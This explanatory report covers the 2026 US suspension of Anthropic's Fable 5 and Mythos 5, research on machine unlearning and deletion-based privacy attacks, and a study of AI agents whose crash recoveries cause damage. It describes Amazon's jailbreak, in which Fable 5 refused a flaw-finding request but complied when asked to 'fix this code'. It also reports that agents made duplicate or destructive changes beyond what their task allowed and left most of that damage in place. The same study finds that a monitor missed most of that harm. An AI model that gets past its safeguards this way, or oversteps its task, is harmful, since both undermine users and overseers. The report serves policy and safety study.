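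Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick's exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By the afternoon of 1 July it was available worldwide through Anthropic's own services, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return as US lifts Anthropic's export control*. Some Glasswing partners outside the United States waited longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access to Mythos 5 with the government on 30 June.

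### Documented losses

Fable 5 had been public for less than four days, so few people had had time to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, reported in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it moved all its Fable 5 agents to Opus 4.8 as soon as the order arrived and moved them back when access returned. The company was advertising how easily its product switches models, but its experience shows that a business with a replacement ready could get through the withdrawal with little trouble. A business that had written Fable 5 into its own programs would have had more to repair.

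Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The complaint, quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026), calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company cannot win back competitive ground lost during a suspension. The disruption to Legion's developers is believable, but the threat to its survival is less so, since its competitors lost Fable 5 on the same evening and could also fall back on Opus 4.8. Legion would have had a stronger argument if Anthropic had managed to sort users by nationality, because competitors with American developers would then have kept the model.

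For the same reason, most foreign employees of Anthropic's customers were no worse off than their American colleagues. At Anthropic, the order barred foreign nationals from models they needed for their work, and the 26 June exemption restored their access only to Mythos 5.

Security teams lost Mythos 5 three days after its release, but some still had Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they had kept it, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. Partners had used this older model to find the 10,000 flaws, so that number is a poor measure of the harm the order did. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost more, because Anthropic had invited it to join Glasswing and it learned on the day of the order that it would not get access.

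### Predicted losses

Most of the harm critics described had not happened yet. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt would cut short a period in which defenders could experiment before attackers had mastered such models. She also warned that a restriction by nationality could slow repairs and split teams that rely on foreign engineers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Her fears are reasonable, but she did not identify a flaw that had gone unrepaired. Some security experts thought the loss mattered less, and had been telling operators of industrial equipment that they did not need Mythos to protect themselves, according to BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026).

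Another worry, raised by experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), was that companies would respond by removing security abilities that defenders use every day, while Chinese developers kept theirs. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June.

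Abroad, the order damaged trust in American suppliers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. His remark is not evidence that losing the model harmed anyone. French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. A week before the order, the White House had issued a memorandum to ensure that no company could cut off AI that US national security staff depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then cut off its allies in much the same way.

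In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that the government might take similar action again and that this could do the company "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Whether there was an error to correct

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach foreign military intelligence services, but he did not explain how. The best public description of Amazon's finding comes from Katie Moussouris, a security researcher to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's paper. Amazon's team asked the models to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where the team had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but when the team asked it to "fix this code", it did. The team then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether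 a repair works. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work, not an error, and that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop all new releases. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

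These tests show that Amazon's examples were easy, but not what would have happened if someone had used the same trick on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have succeeded and Haiku failed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) addresses this. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says Amazon's method got into this margin but no further, so it exposed none of the hacking ability unique to Mythos. That may well be right, but Anthropic had a lot to lose from the opposite conclusion, and Moussouris had seen the paper because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

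The government had reasons to act quickly. Amazon knew the model well and had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so it had little motive to invent a problem. Officials regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any other model on the market, and anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same system. A company can restore a model in a day, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause by Anthropic would have prevented the order.

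This argument supports brief containment while experts examine the evidence. It is a weaker defence of restricting the public for 18 days, or of a rule that treated a British hospital like a Russian intelligence service. The government reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which, if true, would make the order much easier to defend. But Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

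Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, said that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" by inviting controls on advanced models, but he also called the order a significant step towards politicized and centralized control of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's warnings about the technology. Their criticism explains why officials might take a report about Mythos seriously, but it doesn't show whether Amazon's report was serious.

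The government published neither Amazon's paper nor a technical assessment of its own, so outsiders cannot tell how much the jailbreak exposed or judge whether the withdrawal was a correction or a mistake. The withdrawal did harm and had almost no benefit if the jailbreak exposed only routine abilities, but 18 days without the models was a small harm by comparison if the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability.

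Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the government could have published its rating of the danger and its conditions for lifting the order without revealing the method. Other developers could then have checked their own models for the same weakness, and customers could have judged the risk of another shutdown. Sacks denied that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, but secrecy made that suspicion harder to dispel. The four members of Congress offered to hear the evidence in a classified meeting, which would have allowed some outside scrutiny without spreading the jailbreak.

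### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The company announced no change to the underlying model. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described the centre's view accurately, the case for the original order is weaker, because the centre's assessment also covered the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past.

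Less is known about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. The visible change was that the government now approved the list of who could use the model, and Lutnick kept the right to alter that list at any time.

Anthropic also promised the government that, for future models, it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced systems and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work they were already doing together. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of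 attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can find the technique. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, because the key request was as ordinary as "fix this code".

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. If Moussouris is right that Amazon's requests were legitimate, the classifier is an overcorrection that interrupts the work of programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

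## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning removes knowledge from the model itself, whereas the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks requests. If unlearning works, a user who gets past the safeguards still can't extract that knowledge. But it can make the model's answers on other subjects worse and make it easier to find out whose data the developer used, including people who never asked for theirs to be removed.

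### Why a model may have to forget

Privacy law is one reason to remove knowledge from a trained model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian law let people ask a company to delete their data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) interprets this right as covering the data's influence on a trained model as well as the stored record. Copyright is another reason, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). Developers may also want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Sometimes the data are bad, as when researchers retract a dataset after others have trained models on it.

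Developers can remove unwanted records from a model completely by deleting them from the training data and training a new model from scratch, since a model cannot repeat records it was not trained on. This is usually too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training the 2023 model GPT-4, and no company will spend that each time somebody asks for a deletion.

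A method called SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and averages their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. But each small model learns from less data, all of them have to run for every answer, and a batch of requests spread across the parts can take as much computation as retraining everything. Retraining also requires a list of what to remove. That list is easier to make for a person's address, which is in particular documents, than for knowledge of viruses, which a model may have combined from thousands of harmless ones.

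### The objective of approximate unlearning

Most developers who want to remove knowledge from a model therefore adjust it after training. They use the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, the loss for that word is −ln *p*. A confident correct prediction (*p* = 0.9) has a loss of about 0.1, and a very poor one (*p* = 0.01) about 4.6.

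In slightly simplified notation, Xu and colleagues give the quantity that most methods try to make as small as possible:

J = aF + bR + cD

*F* is the removal term, which is small when the model does badly on the forget set. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, *F* is the negative of the average loss on the forget set, so minimizing *J* raises that loss. *R* is the average loss on the retain set, which should stay low. *D*, which some methods omit, measures how far the new model has moved from the original.

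The developer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which set the trade-off between the three aims. Raising *a* makes the forgetting more thorough. Raising *b* better protects the retained material, and raising *c* keeps the whole model closer to its original state, including the part that should change.

Two features of this formula cause most of the trouble. First, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Because −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, the method can always improve its score by making the model worse at the forget set. Newer methods are gentler, such as negative preference optimization, which treats the unwanted texts as examples of rejected answers. Second, *R* protects only what the developer put in the retain set. That set has to represent everything else the model can do, and in some of the experiments below it contained 817 questions.

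### Why related knowledge suffers

A single training step shows how the damage spreads. Suppose the step moves the weights by a small amount η in the direction *g*, which raises the loss on an unwanted text fastest. Some other text has its own steepest direction, *h*. The loss on that other text changes by about

η (g · h)

The product *g* · *h* is large and positive when the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way, so removing one makes the model worse at both. It is near zero when the texts have nothing in common. Texts about how viruses spread and how vaccines work probably depend on many of the same weights.

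Experiments support this. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did the most damage to retained items whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) traced the damage much further from the target. It tested eight unlearning methods on 352,961 multiple-choice questions, generated from Wikipedia at increasing distances from 584 biology topics. With every method, accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance. For example, removing virology may make a model worse on allergies. The accuracy curves were nearly identical across four models, which suggests that the choice of method matters more than the choice of model.

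If damage concentrates near the removed knowledge, a developer can put more of the neighbouring material into the retain set, as *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes. Some neighbours are easy to list, but it is harder to know what happens to the ones nobody thought of.

Unlearning does more damage when deletion requests arrive one after another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model unlearned five batches of data in turn. Each round also weakened the model's knowledge of related data that was due for removal later. When the same procedure was then applied to that data, it overshot, and the model lost more general ability than it did when the researchers removed each batch from a fresh copy. Privacy requests arrive this way, so a test of a single deletion will understate the damage from a year of them.

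### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for damage to neighbouring knowledge that nobody had thought to check. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set.

One forget set had 50 harmful samples about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and the other had 200 samples from a collection of biology texts. A language model picked out keywords from these samples and wrote harmless questions around them. If a dangerous recipe used the word "mix", for example, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model removed any question that the forget set could help answer, and a third graded the replies from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant an incomplete reply or gibberish.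 The original models never received a 1 on these questions.

| Unlearning method | Neighbouring questions graded 1 after unlearning | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus random wrong answers (LLMU) | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent plus a limit on drift (GAKL) | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPOGD) | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% | 6.70 → 6.04 |
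| Disturbing the model's internal activity on biology texts (RMU) | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.26 → 6.96 |

After negative preference optimization, the model gave useless replies to almost a third of the questions on neighbouring topics, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose by a tenth of a point. The model that had unlearned dangerous biology could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, which a nursing student might well ask.

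The study's most quoted figure, a 98.7% failure rate, was bound to be high because the researchers chose the questions for failure. They also trained a separate model to find questions that would make the unlearned one fail, and rewarded it for each failure. They kept only the questions that had produced gibberish and removed near-duplicates. Unlearned models then failed on 82% to 99% of the remaining questions, while the original models failed on 1% at most. The search does show that these failures exist, that they include questions the keyword method had not found, and that the original models could handle those questions. The table above is a better guide to how often a user asking about something near the forbidden subject would encounter a failure.

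Filling the holes proved difficult. Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. After one version of this repair, the model stopped giving useless replies to the neighbouring questions, but a tenth of its replies on the forbidden material were harmful again. After another version, nine tenths of its replies on that material were harmful. A new search found new holes in both repaired models.

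The team then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, three times. Each round kept out the harmful material but moved the damage elsewhere. The share of useless replies to neighbouring questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2%, then to 27.6%, even though 100 of the 161 questions were in the retain set by then.

### Damage to distant subjects

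In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) asked how far the harm spreads and whether a developer can predict it. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately, then tested the resulting model on its forget set, on other passages about the same subject and on passages about the other nine subjects.

The main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For one version of the experiment, gradient ascent on a Llama 3.1 model, a multiple-choice quiz on the passages served as an additional check.

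| Passages tested | Perplexity after, as a multiple of before | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The quiz showed less damage to distant subjects than the perplexities did, but it also showed little forgetting. The model lost about three points on distant subjects and nine on the material it was supposed to forget, so the unintended loss was about a third of the intended one. This was the harshest of three methods, with no term to protect a retain set. The other two did less collateral damage but also removed much less of the target material, raising perplexity on the forget set by between 5% and 65%. In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other material from the same subject,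 and smallest elsewhere.

To predict the damage, Su and colleagues defined a ratio:

ρ = ln(rise in perplexity on the test passages) ÷ ln(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

Here each "rise" is the multiple in the table. A value of 0 means unlearning left the test passages unaffected, and 1 means it damaged them as much as the target. The averages above give roughly 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for the others. The team then trained simple statistical models to estimate ρ from features available before unlearning, such as the length and vocabulary of the texts. The most informative feature was how far apart the forget set and the test passages were in meaning, measured using numerical representations of the texts. The damage was smaller when they were further apart.

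On a new subject, the best of the three predictors accounted for between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and method. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers identified the best predictor after seeing the results. Their evidence on ranking, which matters most to a developer choosing between forget sets, is inconsistent. They report rank correlations of up to 0.93 in one analysis but only 0.54 to 0.59 in a control experiment that used the same testing procedure on Llama. Even the lower correlations would help a developer decide where to test first or which neighbours to add to the retain set, but they are too weak to justify skipping the tests afterwards.

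Unlearning can also affect a model's safety behaviour. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that unlearning confined to one domain made models less likely to refuse harmful requests in others, while the models' MMLU scores barely changed. The experiment altered behaviour rather than removing facts, so it does not show that deleting someone's address would have the same effect.

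### How a deletion can reveal what was deleted

Unlearning is often done to protect privacy, but it can also damage privacy. The usual test for this damage is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a dosing model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease.

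The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. Suppose an attacker already has four people's records and runs each record through the hospital's model before and after a deletion. The attacker treats a confidence of 0.90 or more as a sign that the model trained on the record, and a large drop in confidence as a sign that the record was deleted. The numbers are invented.

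| Person | Confidence before | Confidence after | Guess from the old model alone | Guess from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who asked for deletion | 0.86 | 0.61 | Not in the data | In the data, then deleted |
| Ben, who stayed | 0.96 | 0.97 | In the data | Still in the data |
| Carla, never a patient | 0.58 | 0.57 | Not in the data | Never in the data |
| Dev, who stayed | 0.85 | 0.93 | Not in the data | In the data all along |

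An attacker couldn't tell that Ana's record was in the hospital's training data until she asked the hospital to delete it. The old model's confidence about her was unremarkable, but the new model's is lower, and the drop reveals that her record was removed. The deletion also exposes Dev, who asked for nothing. Without Ana's record, the new model fits his more closely, and since the hospital added nobody, the attacker can conclude that his record was there from the start.

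Chen and colleagues were the first to study what happened to Ana. An attacker doesn't know the right cut-offs in advance, so their attacker trained substitute models on other data, deleted records from them, and trained a classifier to recognize deletions. On one model that barely memorized its data, an ordinary membership attack did no better than guessing (0.5), while the attack that compared both versions scored 0.89 out of 1. Retraining from scratch did not prevent the leak, because it comes from the difference between the two models, and even a perfect deletion changes the model. Deleting several records together did not stop the attack either.

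### How a deletion can expose other people

Dev's problem has been known since Carlini, Papernot and colleagues published *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 models on random halves of a collection of 50,000 small photographs to find out which pictures were easiest to identify as training data. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and started again with the rest.

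The researchers set the attack so that it would wrongly identify a picture as training data only once in 10,000 times. Before any pictures were removed, it identified 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. The researchers therefore expected a rate of 0.1% after removing the others, but the actual rate was 0.6%. By this measure, the remaining pictures were six times as exposed as before, although the absolute risk was still low. The researchers compared the effect to an onion because removing one layer of unusual pictures had exposed another.

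A picture stands out when few others resemble it, but a few even more unusual pictures can mask it. Removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on one target from 66% to 81%, while removing 5,000 at random had almost no effect. The danger therefore depends on who asks for deletion, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that the people most at risk are also the most likely to ask. They also point out that someone could request deletions in order to expose a particular person.

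Retraining caused the onion effect, and approximate methods, which take less computation, have a similar problem. Hayes and colleagues tested two of the best approximate methods then available and found that more than half of the retained records leaked more than before. Some records in the forget set also became easier to identify. Earlier studies had missed much of this because they applied one rule to every record, as the hospital example does. When tested with a stronger attack that builds a separate rule for each record, many methods gave far less protection than their inventors had believed.

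*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) measured the exposure of retained data as a whole. It tested five unlearning methods, including full retraining and SISA, on three collections of images. In all 15 combinations, a standard attack correctly identified more of the retained images as training data after unlearning than before. On one collection, the share rose from about 80% to more than 90% after full retraining. These percentages leave out false alarms about images outside the training data, so part of the rise may come from the attack labeling more images as training data whether or not they are.

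Their own attack, which compares the old model with the new one, is better evidence because its score penalizes false alarms. It sorts records into deleted, retained and never used, so guessing would score about 33%. The attack scored between 57% and 96% on images, and between 59% and 74% on a small language model that the team had trained to classify texts. But the score on one collection fell to 37.5% when neither model had memorized much.

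The attacker in these studies can query both versions and see their exact probabilities. Fu and colleagues tested three defences. For one image model, showing only the final label instead of the probabilities cut the attack's score from 63% to 53% without reducing the model's accuracy. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training cut the score to 44% but lowered accuracy on new images from 68% to 63%. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can have much influence, cut the score to about 35%, but it also lowered accuracy to 50%, which would affect every user of the model.

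### Protecting those who stay

The studies so far measure how much particular models leak. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning has the wrong goal. Most definitions count unlearning as perfect if the result matches a model retrained without the deleted data, but the paper shows that even this result can expose people who did not ask for deletion.

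The simplest example uses a median. Suppose five colleagues earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and their employer publishes the middle value, 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks to be removed from the data. If the employer uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of salaries is even, it now publishes 40. Alice has learned another person's salary, which she could not have learned without asking for her own deletion.

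A critic could argue that the deletion is not to blame, since an exact median reveals somebody's salary from the start. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed tasks that are safe to carry out once, with noise added, but dangerous to repeat after deletions. One task publishes an approximate count of the items whose number of appearances in a list leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Suppose each item appears at most once in the private data, and an attacker has contributed a multiple of three copies of every item.

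The attacker picks some items and asks for the deletion of two copies of each. A picked item now has a remainder of 2 if it is in the private data and 1 if it is not. An item the attacker did not pick has a remainder of 1 or 0, so it is not counted. The published number is therefore the number of picked items in the private data, give or take the noise. Deleting one more copy of each picked item restores its original remainder, and the attacker can pick again. After enough rounds, the published numbers together reveal nearly all of the private data. This version needs many deletions, but for another task a very small number is provably enough.

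Nobody would publish such a statistic in practice, but the proof rules out a general promise that perfect retraining keeps the remaining people safe. It does not show that anyone could reconstruct a chatbot's training data this way. Cohen and colleagues propose instead that someone who sees the original result and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original result and the deleted values already show. Unlike the median, a published total passes this test, because anyone who knows the old total and the deleted number can subtract to get the new total.

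This standard protects Dev but does little for Ana, because it assumes the attacker may know the deleted values. A developer who wants to protect both needs differential privacy or some other limit on what each version reveals.

### What to measure before and after

The tests that developers run most often are poor at detecting this damage. In Ko and colleagues' study, MMLU scores hardly changed, and scores on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, fell by about a tenth in the worst case. Three of the four unlearned models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, probably because its questions were the retain set. MT-Bench was better at detecting the damage. Its score fell by nearly a quarter with LLMU, which was enough to signal a problem.

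Multiple-choice tests miss a lot of damage because a model can pick the right option and still be unable to write a coherent answer. Averaging scores across subjects hides more of it. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if a model lost 30 points in one and none in the others, an average that counted every subject equally would fall by about half a point. Pope and colleagues encountered the same weakness in conventional tests in their general search for side effects.

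A developer should begin before touching the model, because some of the measurements are impossible to reconstruct later. The most useful ones are these:

- **Written answers at several distances.** The questions should cover the forget set, its close neighbours and unrelated subjects, with a separate score for each and none of the questions in the retain set.
- **Exposure of retained records.** The test should use an attack that builds a rule for each record and can compare both versions.
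- **Refusals in every domain,** including those far from the one that is changing.

Afterwards the developer repeats all the earlier checks and searches for new holes, because Ko and colleagues found different failures in each new model. The developer also has to check that the unwanted material is gone. Xu and colleagues distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it, which may still let a determined user recover it. They also warn that the material can survive outside the weights, in a chatbot's memory or in the documents it searches. For example, a model will still repeat an address that was removed from its weights if a search tool retrieves a page containing it.

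Xu and colleagues suggest setting three limits in advance: how much of the target may remain, how much ability the model must keep, and how far anything else may change. The deletion passes only if the model stays within all three. Without fixed limits, testers can be tempted to accept whatever damage they find. The results hold only until the next deletion, which can expose records that were safe after this one.

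### Filtering, retraining or deleting the whole model

A developer who finds the damage too great has other ways to correct the model, and each puts the cost on different people.

| Correction | What happens to the unwanted material | Main cost to the developer | Other people it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | It stays in the model | Running the filter on every conversation | Users whose harmless requests it blocks |
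| Approximate unlearning | It fades, with no guarantee | Some computing and a lot of testing | Users who need related knowledge, and people whose data remain |
| Retraining | It goes, if the developer found every copy | The full price of training, and months of delay | People whose data remain, and users whose answers change |
| Deleting the model | It goes, along with everything else | The whole investment | Everyone who uses the product |

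Filtering takes the fewest resources and is the easiest method to undo. It leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone and doesn't create a second model for an attacker to compare with the original. But people can get around a filter, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can run them without it. Filtering also doesn't help people whose data the developer had no right to keep. For dangerous knowledge in a model that only its developer runs, a filter is usually the better first choice, because the developer can replace a bad filter in an afternoon, while a gap in the model's knowledge may go unnoticed for months.

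Retraining is the better choice for privacy requests if the developer can collect them and carry them out when it next trains a model anyway. The people who asked have to wait, perhaps with a filter blocking their information in the meantime. The new model may also answer unrelated questions differently, because two training runs on the same data don't produce the same weights.

Regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in the Cambridge Analytica affair, which involved a political consultancy's use of data taken from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that came even partly from the illegally collected data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In January 2021, an FTC settlement required the photo app maker Everalbum to destroy, within 90 days, the models it had developed with unlawfully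 collected user data. A year later the company confirmed that it had. CyberScoop counted five such cases from 2019 up to the commission's settlements with Amazon, one of which concerned videos from the company's Ring security cameras.

The commission also wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they had collected unlawfully. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the agency should "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" through unlawful collection, as quoted by LexBlog. A company that had to delete only the photographs could keep the model, the most valuable thing it had made from them. Destroying the model removes that profit and avoids the uncertainty of approximate unlearning. It also leaves no new version to compare with the old one, unless the company trains a replacement.

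However, the order affects the model's users as well as the company. They lose the model whether or not they knew where the data came from, much as Fable 5's users lost access over a dispute they had no part in. That may be fair for a small company's face-recognition model. But if a general model has millions of users, and only a few thousand of the billions of documents it was built from were unlawful, the harm to users could easily exceed the benefit to the people whose data it contained. A court could instead order the company to retrain the model by a certain date and to pay for what it gains from the old model until then.

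The FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

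## AI agents that cause damage while repairing their own work

When a step in a task fails, an AI agent rewrites the step and tries again within seconds, usually without asking anyone. If the first attempt had already changed something outside the agent, such as an order or a file, the second attempt can add to the damage.

### How one order becomes two

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle and note the order number in a spreadsheet. The agent writes a program that orders the kettle and then writes the number in the spreadsheet. The shop accepts the order, but the program crashes because the agent misspelled the spreadsheet's name. The agent sees only an error message. It corrects the spelling and runs the whole program again, which orders a second kettle.

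The crash left a partial execution, in which some steps had taken effect and others had not. Within a single database, engineers prevent this with transactions, which either finish completely or change nothing. But the shop and the spreadsheet belong to different companies, so no transaction covers both. The second kettle is a duplicate effect. The agent fixed the spelling correctly but wrote the new program without accounting for what the first one had already done.

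Programmers usually prevent duplicates by making requests idempotent, so that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Some requests are already idempotent. A shop can receive "set the number of kettles to one" five times without harm, but receiving "add a kettle" five times would add five kettles. For requests like "add a kettle", the sender attaches an identifier, such as K-17, to each operation. The shop stores the identifier with the result, and if a request with the same identifier arrives again, it returns the original order number without sending another kettle.

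This works for ordinary programs because they retry by sending the same message with the same identifier. An agent writes a new request when it retries. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the new request may differ in content and form, so an identifier derived from the first may not match it.

### How often a recovery does harm

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often this kind of recovery goes wrong when the agent's own code causes the crash. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents write programs to do things such as shop, send mail and make payments. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 programs that crashed after at least one step that changes data. In 70.6% of those cases, the agent rewrote the program and sent the same changes again.

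Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so the researchers examined 200 episodes more closely. The episodes came from ten models, with half from models released before 2025 and half from models released in 2025 and 2026. The researchers replayed each run and saved the databases before the crash, just after it and at the end. They compared the first two copies and confirmed that the crashed program had changed something in 145 episodes. Two language models then independently judged what the agent did next, counting an action as harmful if it made a change that the task did not allow. One researcher reviewed the disagreements and every case judged harmful.

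The outcome could be determined in 143 of the 145 episodes, and 30 of those recoveries (21%) were harmful. Older models did harm more often (18 of 61 recoveries, compared with 12 of 82 for newer models) and produced nearly three quarters of the crashes in the full collection. Adjusting for this gives an estimated harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an effect. Another six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product that nobody had asked for or saving the text of a message as a street address. The other four destroyed something that had existed before the crash, for instance by emptying a shopping cart. An agent that clears the cart before adding its product again avoids a duplicate, but it also removes whatever the user had put there.

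The agents almost never repaired this damage. In the whole sample, 51 recoveries contained a harmful action, and the damage was still in place at the end of the run in 49 of them, including all 30 where the databases confirmed a partial execution.

A monitor that looks for repeated calls would miss most of the harm. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raises an alarm if the agent's first program after the crash repeats a type of change that the crashed program had completed. Of its alarms, 91% were correct, and it caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. Among the newer models, it caught 15% of harmful recoveries, because duplications made up only a quarter of the harm. The rule can't detect an agent deleting something for the first time, for example, because that involves no repeated call.

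The researchers don't claim that the crashes caused all of this harm. An agent can also order the wrong product through bad planning, and the study has no comparison group of runs without crashes. The sample is also narrow. The shopping app accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed episodes, and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for 77 of the 143 with a known outcome. Only 9 of the 200 episodes used models from 2026, so the rate for today's strongest agents could be quite different.

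### Attempts to stop the duplicates

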